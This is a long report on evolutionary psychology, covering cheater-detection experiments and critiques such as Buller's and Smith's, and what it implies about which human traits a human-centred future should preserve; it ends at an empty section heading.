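# Evolutionary Psychology as a Guide to What a Human-Centred Future Should Preserve

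## The evolutionary account of the mind and the question put to it

Evolutionary psychology explains the human mind by the problems human ancestors had to solve to survive and raise children. Its founders hold that natural selection equipped every normal human brain with many mechanisms for tasks such as recognising faces, choosing food, finding a mate and keeping friends. They also hold that people still think and feel with these mechanisms, even in modern cities unlike the places where the mechanisms evolved. The field is mostly descriptive, and its researchers study what each mechanism does, how it works and why humans have it.

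Some writers have also used the evolutionary account to ask which human traits should survive if people could redesign human minds or hand the future to minds of another kind. Parental love, sexual jealousy, grief, the craving for sugar and the pleasure of music all have proposed evolutionary explanations, some much better than others, and few people would want to treat all these traits alike. The "AI successionists" described in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) already advocate handing the future to AI.

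A human-centred future is one judged by whether human beings, or the things they care about, continue in it. Either aim could be achieved without the other. Human beings might survive for a million years but lose their curiosity and their attachment to one another, or other minds might go on loving and composing after the last human being had died. Evolutionary psychology bears on both aims because it is a theory of what human beings are like, and what they care about is a large part of that.

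### Selection and its products

Cosmides and Tooby (1993), in their primer *Evolutionary Psychology*, use dung to explain natural selection. Imagine an ancestor whose brain circuits made dung smell sweet. He would eat it, fall ill more often than his neighbours, and leave fewer children than someone whom dung disgusted. Children's circuits tend to resemble their parents', so each generation would contain fewer dung-eaters, until none remained. Whether dung attracts or repels an animal depends on which response helped its ancestors reproduce. Female dung flies, whose larvae feed on dung, descend from flies that flew towards it.

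Natural selection favours reproduction, and survival only so far as it serves reproduction. A circuit that led mothers to risk death for their children could spread even though it shortened the mothers' lives. A gene can also spread by making its bearer help relatives, because they carry copies of the same genes. Biologists call success in passing on one's genes, including the copies that relatives carry, inclusive fitness. In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton gave the condition under which a gene for helping spreads, *rb* > *c*, where *c* is the number of offspring the helper forgoes, *b* is the number of extra offspring the relative gains, and *r* is the relatedness between them. Between full sisters *r* is one half, so a gene that leads a woman to forgo one child to help her sister spreads only if the sister has more than two extra children as a result.

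Real families are more complicated than the inequality. *Resources modify the associations between kin and fertility in historical Finland* (2026) reports that people whose maternal grandmother was still alive when they were 15 went on to have more children. That fits the idea that kin help, though the association cannot show that the grandmother's help was the cause. The findings on brothers and sisters looked more like competition, perhaps over inheritance or spouses, despite siblings' genetic stake in each other.

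Evolution produces adaptations, by-products and noise. An adaptation is a trait that exists because it helped ancestors who had it to leave more surviving relatives. A by-product comes with an adaptation, but selection never favoured it for itself. Bones, for example, contain calcium because it makes them hard, and they are white because calcium salts happen to be white. Noise is random variation with no particular function, such as small differences in the shape of two people's stomachs. By-products can matter a great deal to the people who have them. Cosmides and Tooby point out that the inner ear's sense of balance, an adaptation for walking on two legs, also makes surfing possible, and that people can learn to write because they have mechanisms for learning to speak. Surfing did not help our ancestors leave more children, and literacy is too recent to have shaped the mechanisms it depends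 on.

Explaining what an adaptation is for requires identifying the conditions under which selection favoured it. The literature calls these conditions the "environment of evolutionary adaptedness", and this report calls them the ancestral environment. Cosmides and Tooby define it as a "statistical composite" of the selection pressures behind one adaptation, so different adaptations have different ancestral environments, rather than all sharing the African savannah of popular accounts. Daylight, part of the ancestral environment of the vertebrate eye, stayed much the same for hundreds of millions of years, while the pressures that led human fathers to provide for their young seem to go back only about two million years.

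For most distinctively human mechanisms, the relevant conditions are those of hunter-gatherers. Human ancestors foraged for two million years in the Pleistocene, and farming is some ten thousand years old, half of one per cent of that time. Cosmides, Tooby and Barkow (1992), in *Evolutionary Psychology and Conceptual Integration*, argue that ten thousand years is too short for selection to assemble a complex new mechanism, which needs many parts, each an improvement on what came before. They add that if selection had worked that fast, peoples with a long history of farming would differ sharply in mental design from peoples who hunted and gathered until recently, which they do not. The argument covers only complex designs, since simple changes can spread faster, as the ability to digest milk in adulthood did among herding peoples well within those ten thousand years.

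The discussion below also relies on biologists' distinction between proximate and ultimate explanations. A proximate explanation of why someone salts an egg is that salt sets off certain receptors on the tongue and tastes pleasant. The ultimate explanation is that ancestors who liked salt obtained a mineral the body needs and left more children. Both explanations can be true, and the ultimate one is not a hidden motive. A father who gets up at three in the morning for a crying baby does it because the crying distresses him and he loves the child. Men like him exist because such fathers left more surviving children, but he is not thinking about that when he gets up.

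### From sociobiology to *The Adapted Mind*

Darwin predicted in 1859 that psychology would one day rest on an evolutionary foundation, but the modern programme grew more directly out of sociobiology, the study of the biological basis of social behaviour, which the biologist Edward O. Wilson set out in a 1975 book. Sociobiologists looked for the evolutionary advantage in animal and human behaviour such as altruism, mating preferences and conflict between parents and offspring. Cosmides and Tooby (1987), in *From Evolution to Behavior*, objected that the sociobiologists had skipped a step. Parents pass on genes rather than behaviour, and those genes help to build brains, which produce behaviour in response to circumstances. Selection can therefore act only on the mechanisms that produce behaviour. Their subtitle called psychology, the study of those mechanisms, the "missing link".

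Around the same time Cosmides and Tooby moved from Harvard to the University of California, Santa Barbara, joining the anthropologist Donald Symons. With the anthropologist Jerome Barkow they edited *The Adapted Mind* (1992), which gave the programme its settled form. The philosopher Kim Sterelny and the psychologist Julie Fitness, in *Introduction*, regard it as a "canonical formulation" and an advance on Wilson, and credit it with avoiding the defects of earlier evolutionary theories of human nature. The editors' introduction states three premises: there is a universal human nature, which lies in evolved psychological mechanisms and not necessarily in outward customs; those mechanisms are adaptations; and they fit the life of Pleistocene hunter-gatherers, not necessarily modern life.

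The school's best-known claim is that the mind has many specialised parts, "hundreds or thousands" of them in a phrase of Cosmides and Tooby's that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Psychology* quotes. They reason that, just as a screwdriver makes a poor saw and a liver cannot pump blood, a single general-purpose learning device would be bad at most of what a mind has to do. A woman who picked a husband with the circuits she uses for picking food would, they suggest, end up with a large chocolate bar. They reject the view of the mind as a blank slate, on which a few general capacities take all their content from experience and culture. More than twenty years later, Tooby and Cosmides (2015) were still arguing against it in *The Theoretical Foundations of Evolutionary Psychology*.

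Experiments support part of this account. The encyclopedia describes work by John Garcia and Robert Koelling, who found in 1966 that rats readily learn to avoid a food that made them sick, yet fail to connect sickness with a light or a sound. Susan Mineka and Michael Cook reported in 1988 that a laboratory-raised monkey came to fear snakes after watching another monkey's fear of them, but did not learn to fear flowers in the same way. So these animals, at least, learn some associations more easily than others. These results don't show that the human mind has hundreds of separate devices, but the question of what to preserve requires only that human beings share some evolved traits. If they shared none, and nearly everything people care about came from culture, preserving it would mean looking after institutions and traditions, and biology would have little to add.

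### People as adaptation executers

According to evolutionary psychologists, natural selection built the mind to spread genes, but it does not follow that people fundamentally want to spread them. They call people "adaptation executers" rather than "fitness maximisers". A fitness maximiser would choose each action for its effect on inclusive fitness, whereas an adaptation executer runs inherited mechanisms whether or not they still have the effect that led selection to favour them.

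Contraception shows most plainly that people can have the desires selection gave them without wanting to spread their genes. Selection gave people sexual desire, which led to children among their ancestors, but it did not give them a desire for copies of their genes. Of the 1.9 billion women of reproductive age in 2021, 874 million were using modern contraceptive methods, according to the World Health Organization's *Family planning/contraception methods* (2025). In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines people who did want to maximise copies of their genes. They would have sex only to reproduce and would give up sweets as soon as sweets stopped helping them spread their genes. A grandmother past childbearing would look after her grandchildren until she used more resources than she contributed, and then kill herself.

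Yudkowsky argues that evolution did not produce creatures that deliberately pursue inclusive fitness because their brains could not have known enough to do so. Inclusive fitness is a twentieth-century concept, and no animal could foresee that eating fat in autumn would lead by several stages to offspring in summer. Selection could, however, attach a reward to something close at hand that tended to go with reproduction, such as the taste of an apple, and leave the animal to work out how to get more apples. When human ancestors became able to plan, they planned for the rewards they already had. As a result, humans want sugar, sex, company, status and the welfare of their children, each for its own sake.

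A chess program maximises its chances of winning by executing instructions, and people could likewise maximise fitness by executing adaptations. In a stable environment it may be hard to tell whether people are maximising fitness or only executing adaptations, but the difference shows when conditions change. A fitness maximiser that discovered condoms would see at once that they defeated its purpose, whereas people were delighted with them.

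A subtler defence of the maximiser holds that parents who have two children and educate them well end up with more great-grandchildren than parents who have six. Researchers at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine tested this over as many as four generations. The Royal Society's *Small family size increases the wealth of descendants but reduces evolutionary success* (2012) reports that smaller families had richer and more successful descendants, but fewer of them. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder (2016) reach the same conclusion in their review of the field, *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation*, finding that modern families are much smaller than any model of optimal reproduction would predict.

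Their review also shows that contraception alone does not explain low fertility. Contraceptives let people have sex without having children, but do not explain why so many couples want two children and not five. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder suggest that parents copy the most prestigious families around them and behave as if investing more in each child will always improve that child's prospects in a labour market that rewards rare skills. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* (2016) lists the two explanations separately in a table of rival theories. One emphasises contraception, which separates sex from reproduction, and the other emphasises parents' investment in their children's skills. Low fertility is not adaptive under either. The dispute is over which inherited desire drives it, the desire for sex or the desire to see one's children do well. In both cases people are pursuing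 things they want, though they pass on fewer of their genes as a result.

A trait can be an adaptation and no longer be adaptive, so one cannot test whether it is an adaptation by counting the children of people who have it today. Symons (1990) argued this in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* against colleagues who did much of their work that way. When such a trait now has harmful or pointless results, researchers call this mismatch.

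If people wanted only to spread their genes, the traits to keep would be whichever spread those genes best. Yudkowsky asks whether anyone would want to fill the galaxies with "maximally efficient replicators", and assumes that humans, given their nature, would not. Because what a trait evolved to do can differ this widely from what people value in it, no evolutionary explanation can by itself justify a recommendation.

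### The argument in steps

The claim that a good future must keep some trait because it belongs to human nature has at least six parts, which writers tend to present as one. Let T be the trait and F its evolved function, the effect for which selection favoured it.

1. T is an adaptation for F. (Empirical.)
2. Human beings share T. (Empirical.)
3. The fact that T is a shared adaptation for F bears on T's worth. (Ethical.)
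4. People can, or cannot, alter T without loss. (Empirical as to what would change; ethical as to whether the change is a loss.)
5. T will, or will not, survive if nobody acts to protect it. (Empirical, and a forecast.)
6. So a human-centred future should, or should not, keep T. (Ethical.)

Even if biologists established beyond doubt that parents' love for their children is an adaptation, that it is found in every society, and that some future economy would erode it, that would not settle whether anyone ought to preserve it. That depends on the third step, or on some other reason for valuing parental love. Many people have such a reason without knowing anything about inclusive fitness. For them, the trait's evolutionary history may not affect its worth, but may still matter a good deal to whether they could alter it safely and whether it would last if they left it alone.

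A trait can also deserve keeping even if it is not an adaptation. Reading is a by-product of evolved abilities, and hardly anyone would give it up for that reason. The conclusion that a trait should be preserved is ambiguous in the same way as "human-centred". Someone who wants a future with parental love may mean that human parents should go on loving their children, or that parents of some kind, human or not, should go on loving theirs.

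## Testing whether a trait is an adaptation

An argument based on a trait's evolved function fails if the trait did not evolve for that function. Almost any human habit might have helped hunter-gatherers somehow, but biologists require much more than a possible benefit before they call a trait an adaptation.

The evolutionary biologist George Williams set the usual standard in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966), where he called adaptation a "special and onerous concept" that biologists should use only when they need it. A flying fish that leaves the water must come down again or die, but gravity explains the descent, so there is no need to suppose that selection gave the fish a mechanism for falling. A fox that walks to a henhouse after heavy snow treads down a path that makes its next trip easier, but that does not mean foxes' paws evolved to pack snow.

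Williams looked for special design, a fit between a trait and a problem that is too close for chance or some other function to explain. The test is whether the trait solves the problem reliably, precisely and economically. The eye easily meets these criteria for seeing. A fox's paw meets them for running but not for packing snow, which it does no better than any other foot of its size.

### From an ancestral problem to an experiment

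Cosmides and Tooby (2015), in *Adaptations for Reasoning About Social Exchange*, use optics to explain how to look for special design in the mind. Any device that forms an image from reflected light, such as a camera or an eye, has to meet certain requirements. Someone who knows them can see why the cornea is transparent, the iris can narrow and the lens has its particular shape. The procedure for a mental mechanism has four steps.

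1. State a problem that ancestors met again and again, and whose solution affected how many surviving relatives they left.
2. Work out what any mechanism that solved the problem would have to do.
3. Test whether people have a mechanism that does those things.
4. Choose tests that would come out differently if the trait were a by-product of something else, or if people simply learned it.

To test whether a trait is an adaptation, researchers need to work out what the mechanism must do before they check what it does, so that their prediction can turn out to be wrong. If they notice that people blush and only then think of a use for blushing, they haven't tested whether it is an adaptation.

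### Detecting cheaters

Cosmides and Tooby's test case is the exchange of favours, in which one person provides a benefit on condition that the other provides something in return. Toma, a !Kung man from the Kalahari, for example, gave especially generous presents of eland fat to people who owned things he wanted. Anthropologists have found such exchanges in every society they have described, but zoologists have reported them in only a handful of other species, including chimpanzees and vampire bats.

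Game theory shows why exchange is hard to evolve. Suppose that helping someone costs *c* and is worth *b* to the person helped, with *b* larger than *c*. After each meeting, two people have a probability *w* of meeting again, so they meet 1/(1 − *w*) times on average. Two people who help only those who return the help each gain (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) in total. A cheater who meets such a person gains *b* once and nothing afterwards. Cheating therefore gains less than returning help if (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) > *b*, which simplifies to *w* > *c*/*b*. If help costs 1 and is worth 4, the partners need a better than one-in-four chance of meeting again. This is a simple version of a result that the political scientist Robert Axelrod and William Hamilton published in 1981. It holds only if helpers notice who has failed to return help. Otherwise, the cheater collects *b* at every meeting and does better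 than people who return help.

A mechanism that keeps exchange going must therefore detect people who take a benefit without meeting the condition attached to it. Cosmides and Tooby also reasoned that it must handle unfamiliar exchanges, since people trade many kinds of goods and services, and that it must be able to take either party's perspective. It should also respond much more to deliberate cheating than to honest mistakes, because a partner who forgot once may still be a good partner.

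To look for such a mechanism, Cosmides (1989), in *The logic of social exchange*, used a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason had devised in 1966. In one version, four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show A, G, 7 and 8. People are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule that if there is an A on one side, there is a 7 on the other. The answer is the A and the 8, because the A might have another number on its back and the 8 might have an A, and either would break the rule. The 7 doesn't help, because the rule allows other letters to go with a 7. Only about 10 per cent of people get it right, according to Sperber, Cara and Girotto (1995), in *Relevance theory explains the selection task*. Most choose the A and the 7, or the A alone.

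Realistic subject matter does not help people much with these puzzles, and even a term's course in logic makes no difference. Cosmides and Tooby gave 111 students a rule about an invented illness, "If a person has Ebbinghaus disease, then that person will be forgetful", and 26 per cent chose correctly. But when the rule was that teenagers who borrowed their parents' car must refill its tank, 76 per cent correctly chose to check the teenager who had borrowed the car and the teenager who had not filled the tank, though the two puzzles have the same logical form. They call a rule like the one about the car a social contract, because it makes a benefit conditional on meeting a requirement.

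Students know more about borrowed cars than about rare diseases, so familiarity might explain the difference. Cosmides therefore invented rules for imaginary cultures, such as that only men with tattooed faces eat cassava root. In one story, cassava root was a rationed benefit to which only tattooed men were entitled. In another, the rule was only an observation, and tattooed men might have eaten cassava root because it grew where they lived. In each experiment, she gave 24 Harvard students four puzzles apiece. The table shows how many chose the two correct cards.

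| Kind of rule | Experiment 1 (a law of the group) | Experiment 2 (a bargain between two people) |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar, told as a social contract | 75% | 71% |
| Unfamiliar, told as a description | 21% | 25% |
| Abstract, about letters and numbers | 25% | 29% |
| Familiar, about cities and transport | 46% | 38% |

Cosmides tested whether social contracts merely help people to think logically by reversing the rule to "If a man has a tattoo on his face, then he eats cassava root." A logician would check the tattooed man and the man not eating cassava root, neither of whom can have cheated. Someone looking for cheaters would still check the man without a tattoo and the man eating cassava root. In two experiments with reversed rules, 67 and 75 per cent of students picked the possible cheaters, and only one student in 48 gave the logical answer.

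The psychologists Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak proposed that people learn a general scheme for reasoning about permission, which would cover social contracts and many other rules. Cosmides and Tooby responded by testing two rules about tying a piece of red volcanic rock round one's ankle. When adolescents had to wear the rock to go out at night, 80 per cent of subjects found the possible rule-breakers, but when they had to wear it to take out the rubbish, only 44 per cent did. Both rules grant permission, but only going out at night is a benefit. In another experiment, 68 per cent succeeded when the person who might break the rule had a motive to cheat, and 27 per cent when she was well-meaning but inattentive. Platt and Griggs also found that people did better with social contracts, in four experiments with 760 people (*Darwinian algorithms and the Wason selection task*, 1993).

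### The Shiwiar and the patient R.M.

Harvard students have grown up among shops, contracts and examinations. In *Cross-cultural evidence of cognitive adaptations for social exchange among the Shiwiar*, Sugiyama, Tooby and Cosmides (2002) therefore gave the puzzle to the Shiwiar, who live by hunting, fishing and gardening in the Ecuadorian Amazon. To include people who could not read, they put photographs behind small paper doors and played the instructions in Shiwiar from a cassette. One rule allowed only people with a tattoo marking them as married to eat a nut described as an aphrodisiac. Another offered the use of a motorboat in return for a basket of fish.

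Of the 21 Shiwiar who took part, 81 to 86 per cent chose each card that could expose a cheater, compared with 75 to 92 per cent of Harvard students on similar puzzles. But the Shiwiar often asked to see other cards as well, and only 33 per cent chose exactly the right two cards on one social contract and 48 per cent on the other. On a descriptive rule about butterflies and flowers, 14 per cent chose the right two, and guessing would give about 6 per cent. Sugiyama and colleagues think the participants chose extra cards because they were curious about who had been generous and were not used to tests that require ignoring interesting information.

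That is plausible, but the numbers are small. The 33 per cent was seven people and the 14 per cent was three. The researchers calculated that a sample of 21 gave them only a 34 per cent chance of detecting an effect of that size, and they had already tested everyone in the village who was willing. The study is good evidence that Amazonian villagers notice possible cheaters, but weaker evidence about why, because it compared social contracts only with a descriptive rule.

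More direct evidence that the ability is separate from other reasoning comes from R.M., a man who injured his brain in a bicycle accident in 1974. The injury damaged his orbitofrontal cortex, behind the forehead, and cut off the amygdala on both sides from much of its input. In *Selective impairment of reasoning about social exchange in a patient*, Stone, Cosmides and colleagues (2002) tested him on social contracts and on precaution rules, such as "If you work with toxic chemicals, then you have to wear a safety mask". Uninjured people did about equally well on the two kinds, scoring 70 and 71 per cent. R.M. scored 70 per cent on precautions but 39 per cent on social contracts. Two other patients with overlapping injuries did about equally well on both, although one of them had lost more brain tissue than R.M.

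R.M. could solve the logic puzzles as long as they were about danger. Stone and colleagues report that he had difficulty with his own financial decisions, and that his family said he did not realise when someone was taking advantage of him. The researchers would have liked to find a patient with the opposite pattern, who could reason about cheating but not about danger, because that would have made the case much stronger.

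Even if an ability is cleanly separate from others in the adult brain, natural selection may not have produced it. Some people lose the ability to read after a stroke but can still speak and write, and nobody infers from this that reading evolved by natural selection. R.M.'s injury is evidence that human adults use a specialized mechanism to detect cheaters, but it does not show whether they inherited or acquired that mechanism.

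### What do the cards measure?

The anthropologist Dan Sperber and his colleagues doubted that the puzzle measures reasoning about cheaters. In their account, people hardly reason about the cards. They understand the rule as they would any remark, by drawing the consequences that come most easily to mind until the remark seems relevant enough, and then choose the cards that bear on those consequences. Whether they get the right answer depends on whether the forbidden combination comes to mind.

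Suppose a doctor says that if a child has had a certain vaccine, the child will not catch measles. Anyone who wants to check this will think at once of a vaccinated child with measles, and so will correctly look at the vaccinated children and the children with measles, even though the rule has nothing to do with cheating. Experimenters had known since 1972 that about 60 per cent of people succeed when a rule has the form "if P, then not Q". Sperber and colleagues predicted that people would do well on any subject if the forbidden combination was easy to think of and worth thinking about, and they reported four experiments in support. A person who takes a benefit without meeting its conditions is both easy to think of and worth thinking about, which would explain why people do well on rules about social contracts.

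Girotto, Kemmelmeier and colleagues (2001), in *Inept reasoners or pragmatic virtuosos?*, then showed that the same rule could lead people to the right or wrong cards, both when they were testing whether it was true and when they were looking for people who broke it. Cosmides, Tooby and Laurence Fiddick had replied in 2000 that specialised mechanisms take over from ordinary comprehension when a rule is about exchange. Sperber and Girotto, in *Use or misuse of the selection task?*, rejected this and argued that some of their opponents' puzzles were simple sorting exercises that only looked like Wason's task. The anthropologist Scott Atran, in *A cheater-detection module?*, also doubts the evolutionary interpretation of the card task.

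The philosopher Jerry Fodor made a different objection in 2000, which Cosmides and Tooby report and answer. People checking whether a disease causes forgetfulness are reasoning about a rule that may be false, while people checking whether teenagers have filled the tank are reasoning from a rule already in force. Fodor thought the second task was easier whatever the rule concerns. If so, the large difference in success came from comparing two different kinds of task. This is a fair criticism of the early experiments, but it does not explain the volcanic rock results, since the elders' rule was in force in both versions and only the benefit changed. It also does not explain why people did worse when the rule-breaker was merely careless.

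The relevance account explains those results better. A girl who slips out at night without permission is more interesting than one who takes out the rubbish improperly dressed, and a swindler is more interesting than someone absent-minded. But this kind of explanation can fit any result, so testing it requires specifying in advance which combinations people will find interesting. R.M.'s case is harder to explain this way, because he evidently understood the puzzles about danger. A defender could reply that he also had trouble with words for mental states and recognising social blunders, so stories about other people's motives may have meant less to him.

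Cosmides and her colleagues have shown that people are unusually good at these puzzles when someone may be taking a benefit dishonestly. It is less certain that the puzzles reveal a mechanism specialised for detecting cheaters, mainly because so much of the evidence comes from one kind of puzzle. Sperber's group accepted that people might have such a mechanism but argued that the puzzles were not a good way to find it.

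### Could people learn to detect cheaters?

A specialised ability need not be inherited. The geneticist H. Allen Orr suggested that an animal with a big enough brain may work out for itself that certain behaviour is to its advantage. Cosmides and Tooby object that he named no testable process of reasoning or learning, and they argue against the candidates they can identify. All animals can learn from reward and punishment, yet few exchange favours, so that kind of learning cannot be enough to produce the ability. Standard economic models depend on payoffs, and a person loses the same amount whether someone fails to return a favour by accident or on purpose, but people distinguish sharply between the two.

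General intelligence does not seem to explain the ability either. *Detecting Cheaters without Thinking* (2013) reports that people solved social contracts just as well while doing a second task, though they did worse on another version of the puzzle. Young children are good at it too. The psychologists Paul Harris and María Núñez told three- and four-year-olds about a girl whose mother said she must wear an apron if she rode her bicycle. Between 72 and 83 per cent of the three-year-olds picked the picture of her being naughty, while children of three and four were right only 40 per cent of the time with descriptive rules. Four-year-olds called a deliberate breach naughty 81 per cent of the time and an accidental one 10 per cent of the time.

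This makes slow learning in adulthood unlikely, but it does not rule out early learning. By the age of three, most children have heard many rules about what they must do before they get what they want, and children everywhere live among people who exchange favours. Such a universal experience could produce a universal skill. Some psychologists think culture can produce specialised mental abilities in much this way, and call them "cognitive gadgets". Cosmides and Tooby's case against learning is therefore strongest against the theories of learning they name.

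### Spandrels and just-so stories

The best-known attack on this way of explaining traits is older than evolutionary psychology. In 1979 the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin published *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*. The dome of St Mark's in Venice rests on rounded arches, and two arches that meet at a right angle leave a tapering triangular space between them, which Gould and Lewontin called a spandrel. These spaces are an unavoidable result of putting a dome on arches, although mosaics fill them so well that a visitor might think the architect built the arches to make room for the mosaics.

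Gould and Lewontin accused their fellow biologists of dividing an animal into traits, inventing a use for each, and inventing another if the first proved wrong, without seriously considering that the trait might have no use. They compared this reasoning to that of Dr Pangloss in Voltaire's *Candide*, who argues that noses exist to support spectacles. Critics call such explanations "just-so stories", after Rudyard Kipling's tales of how the leopard got his spots and the camel his hump.

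Gould and Lewontin criticised a study of mountain bluebirds by the biologist David Barash. He placed a stuffed male near the nests of two pairs while the resident males were away, once before the females had laid their eggs and twice afterwards. The males attacked the dummy, and their own mates, most fiercely the first time. Barash concluded that males guard against rivals while a rival could still father the chicks. Gould and Lewontin pointed out that by the later trials the males might have learned that the dummy was harmless. Barash could have tested this by showing the dummy to some males for the first time after the eggs were laid.

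The criticism was justified, and researchers can answer it by running the sort of control that Barash left out. The experiments on cheaters consist largely of such controls. They compare the same cassava rule in two stories, the same rule reversed, and the same ankle ornament with and without a benefit. Cosmides and Tooby also have a point that critics should have to defend by-product explanations in the same way. These explanations are as easy to make up as adaptive ones, and a serious by-product explanation specifies the adaptation that the trait comes with and makes predictions of its own.

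### Buller on jealousy and the Stone Age

In *Adapting Minds* (2005), the philosopher David Buller examined the evidence for the field's favourite findings. On cheater detection he made a similar complaint to Fodor's, that the experiments compared two kinds of conditional rule. His discussion of jealousy raises a different difficulty. In 1992 the psychologist David Buss and his colleagues asked students whether they would be more upset by a partner having sex with someone else or falling in love with someone else. Sixty per cent of the men and 17 per cent of the women chose sex. Buss explained this by uncertainty about fatherhood. A man whose partner slept with a rival might spend years raising the rival's child, whereas a woman always knew that her children were hers and had more to fear from losing her partner's support.

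Buller thought that men and women might have the same evolved jealousy, which responds to anything that threatens the relationship, but different beliefs about the opposite sex. If men tend to believe that women have sex only with men they love, they will see a woman's affair as the end of the relationship. Both explanations are evolutionary and fit the students' answers, but they have very different implications for changing jealousy. Teaching people something new about the opposite sex might shift a belief but would do much less to an inherited difference.

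Buller also doubted that researchers could carry out the first step, describing the ancestral problem. "Choosing a mate" is too vague to show what design would solve it. The detailed problem depended on how ancestors already lived and felt, for example on whether couples stayed together and whether fathers helped, and nobody knows enough about their minds to say. This objection is strongest against theories that need a particular pattern of courtship or family life. Theories about exchanging favours escape it because they require only that people met repeatedly and could help each other without giving up much, and nobody doubts that about hunter-gatherers.

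### The matching problem

In *Is Evolutionary Psychology Possible?* (2020), the philosopher Subrena Smith argued that to explain present behaviour by ancestral selection, evolutionary psychologists must show that a mechanism in people's minds today corresponds to one that selection favoured in the past, descends from it, and still has the same function. She called this "the matching problem". Minds leave no fossils, and behaviour that looks the same could come from different mechanisms. In a 2020 piece for Prosocial World, she described the problem as irresolvable, which would mean that there can be no true evolutionary explanations of how people behave now.

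The biologist Jerry Coyne called Smith's demand too strict on his website, Why Evolution Is True. *Did a philosopher make evolutionary psychology impossible?* (2020) argues that nobody could show that the exact neural pathways behind a behaviour are those of our ancestors, but that comparisons with other primates and successful predictions can still raise confidence in an explanation. One test it suggests, whether less promiscuous men have fewer children, is a poor choice because, as Symons argued, the number of children people have today is weak evidence of what selection favoured before contraception. Comparison with other species is much better evidence. In *Pinker weighs in on the evolutionary psychology is impossible paper* (2020), on the same website, the psychologist Steven Pinker suspected Smith of political motives, but these would not make her argument wrong.

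Prosocial World's *Is evolutionary psychology impossible* accepts Smith's conditions and says most evolutionary psychologists would too. On this view, the conditions simply add to the list of features that distinguish an adaptation from other traits. Reading does not qualify because many people never learn it and whole societies have done without it. A complex ability that develops in every normal child, in every society, is a better candidate, because everyone most likely inherited it from common ancestors.

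Smith is right that this is an inference, but biologists make similar inferences about the rest of the body. Hearts rarely fossilise, yet biologists are confident that human ancestors' hearts pumped blood, because the hearts of all living mammals do. Such inferences are still possible despite the matching problem, but they depend on having relatives to compare, and our closest relatives, such as the Neanderthals, are extinct. Buller had stressed this too. A trait shared with monkeys, such as the readiness to learn a fear of snakes, is fairly easy to trace, but traits found only in humans are much harder, and these include many of the things people most want the future to keep, such as art, humour and moral argument.

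### Grading a claim about function

These objections barely affect some claims about function but seriously weaken others, so accepting or rejecting all the claims together would be a mistake. The claims fall roughly into four grades.

1. *Possible.* Someone has described how the trait could have helped ancestors, but nobody has tested the idea against a rival.
2. *Supported.* Researchers predicted particular features of the trait from an ancestral problem and found them, but another explanation fits about as well.
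3. *Well supported.* The predictions succeeded, in different populations and with different methods, and the explanations that critics proposed have failed.
4. *Established.* Separate evidence from genes, fossils or related species connects the present trait with the ancestral one and its function.

The eye belongs in the fourth grade. So does the ability to digest milk in adulthood, because geneticists have identified the variants responsible and traced their spread in ancient DNA. Mothers' attachment to their infants comes close, because other mammals also care for their young and some of the same hormones are involved. Cheater detection falls between the second and third grades. The predictions were precise and mostly correct, but nearly all the tests use Wason's cards, the Amazonian sample was small, and the brain evidence depends heavily on one man. The proposed sex difference in jealousy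 is in the second grade, and many popular explanations of human behaviour are only in the first.

A weak grade matters most when an argument uses the trait's function as a premise. Someone might argue that jealousy evolved to protect men from raising other men's children, that paternity tests now do this better, and that future people could therefore give up jealousy without loss. If Buller's explanation is right, jealousy protects relationships, which paternity tests don't do. Anyone who gives Buss's explanation a 40 per cent chance of being true can give this argument at most a 40 per cent chance of being sound, and less if they doubt its other steps.

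Weak evidence that a trait is an adaptation is not evidence that it is a by-product. Anyone who wants to discard a trait as an accident of evolution is also making a claim about its history and needs evidence for it. When nobody knows what a trait is for, the harm that removing it might cause is also unknown, which is a reason for caution.

Other arguments for preserving a trait do not depend on what it evolved for. Suppose someone proposed making people more trusting by suppressing their ability to notice cheaters. Whether this could be done without impairing their other reasoning depends partly on whether Cosmides or Sperber is right about how the ability works. But R.M. lacked the ability, and his family reported that others could take advantage of him without his realising. That counts against the proposal whatever the ability evolved for.

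## Finding out how widely a trait is shared

An adaptation need not be universal. The ability to digest milk in adulthood is among the best-established human adaptations, yet about two-thirds of the world's adults digest milk sugar poorly. Similarly, someone who wants the future to keep human courtship or the human sense of fairness may be describing the habits of one country or one sex. If so, a future built to that description would preserve something many people never had.

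### Why complex adaptations should be nearly universal

Only a survey can show who has a simple trait such as milk digestion. For complex traits, Tooby and Cosmides (1990) gave a theoretical reason, in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*, to expect that nearly everyone has them. A complex organ needs hundreds or thousands of genes working together, and each child receives a random half of each parent's genes. Suppose a mental mechanism needed fifty particular genes, and nine people in ten carried each one. If chance alone decided who carried which, only 0.9⁵⁰ of people, or about one in 200, would have all fifty, and parents who had the whole mechanism would seldom pass it on complete. Even if 99 people in 100 carried each gene, two in five would lack at least one.

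Such a mechanism can therefore develop only from genes that almost everyone already carries. A useful new gene spreads until it is nearly universal, and later changes can then build on it. Human stomachs vary in size, shape and acidity but have the same basic design, and Tooby and Cosmides expect the same of the mind. Genes may give one person a shorter temper than another, but both have the same machinery for anger.

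Human beings differ genetically in many ways, and Tooby and Cosmides attribute most of this variety to disease. Germs breed so fast that they can adapt to one person's proteins within that person's lifetime, so parents gain by having children whose proteins differ from their own. Tooby and Cosmides compare people to three houses with the same floor plan, one of wood, one of brick and one of stone. Termites from the first house cannot eat the others, though the residents would find all three alike. By the figures they cite, 85 per cent of human genetic variation is among members of the same group, 8 per cent is between nations or tribes of one race, and 7 per cent is between races. This makes it unlikely that different peoples have different mental designs, though it does not rule out differences that depend on one or two genes.

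Tooby and Cosmides also distinguish inherited traits from heritable ones, which people often confuse. A trait is inherited if genes help to build it, and heritable to the extent that genetic differences account for the differences between people. Everyone inherits two legs, but the heritability of having two legs is practically zero, because people who have fewer have usually lost one in an accident. Selection tends to remove heritable differences, since the better version of a gene spreads until everyone has it. High heritability is therefore a sign that a trait is *not* a complex adaptation, although many people take it as evidence of one.

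### Men and women, circumstances and rare strategies

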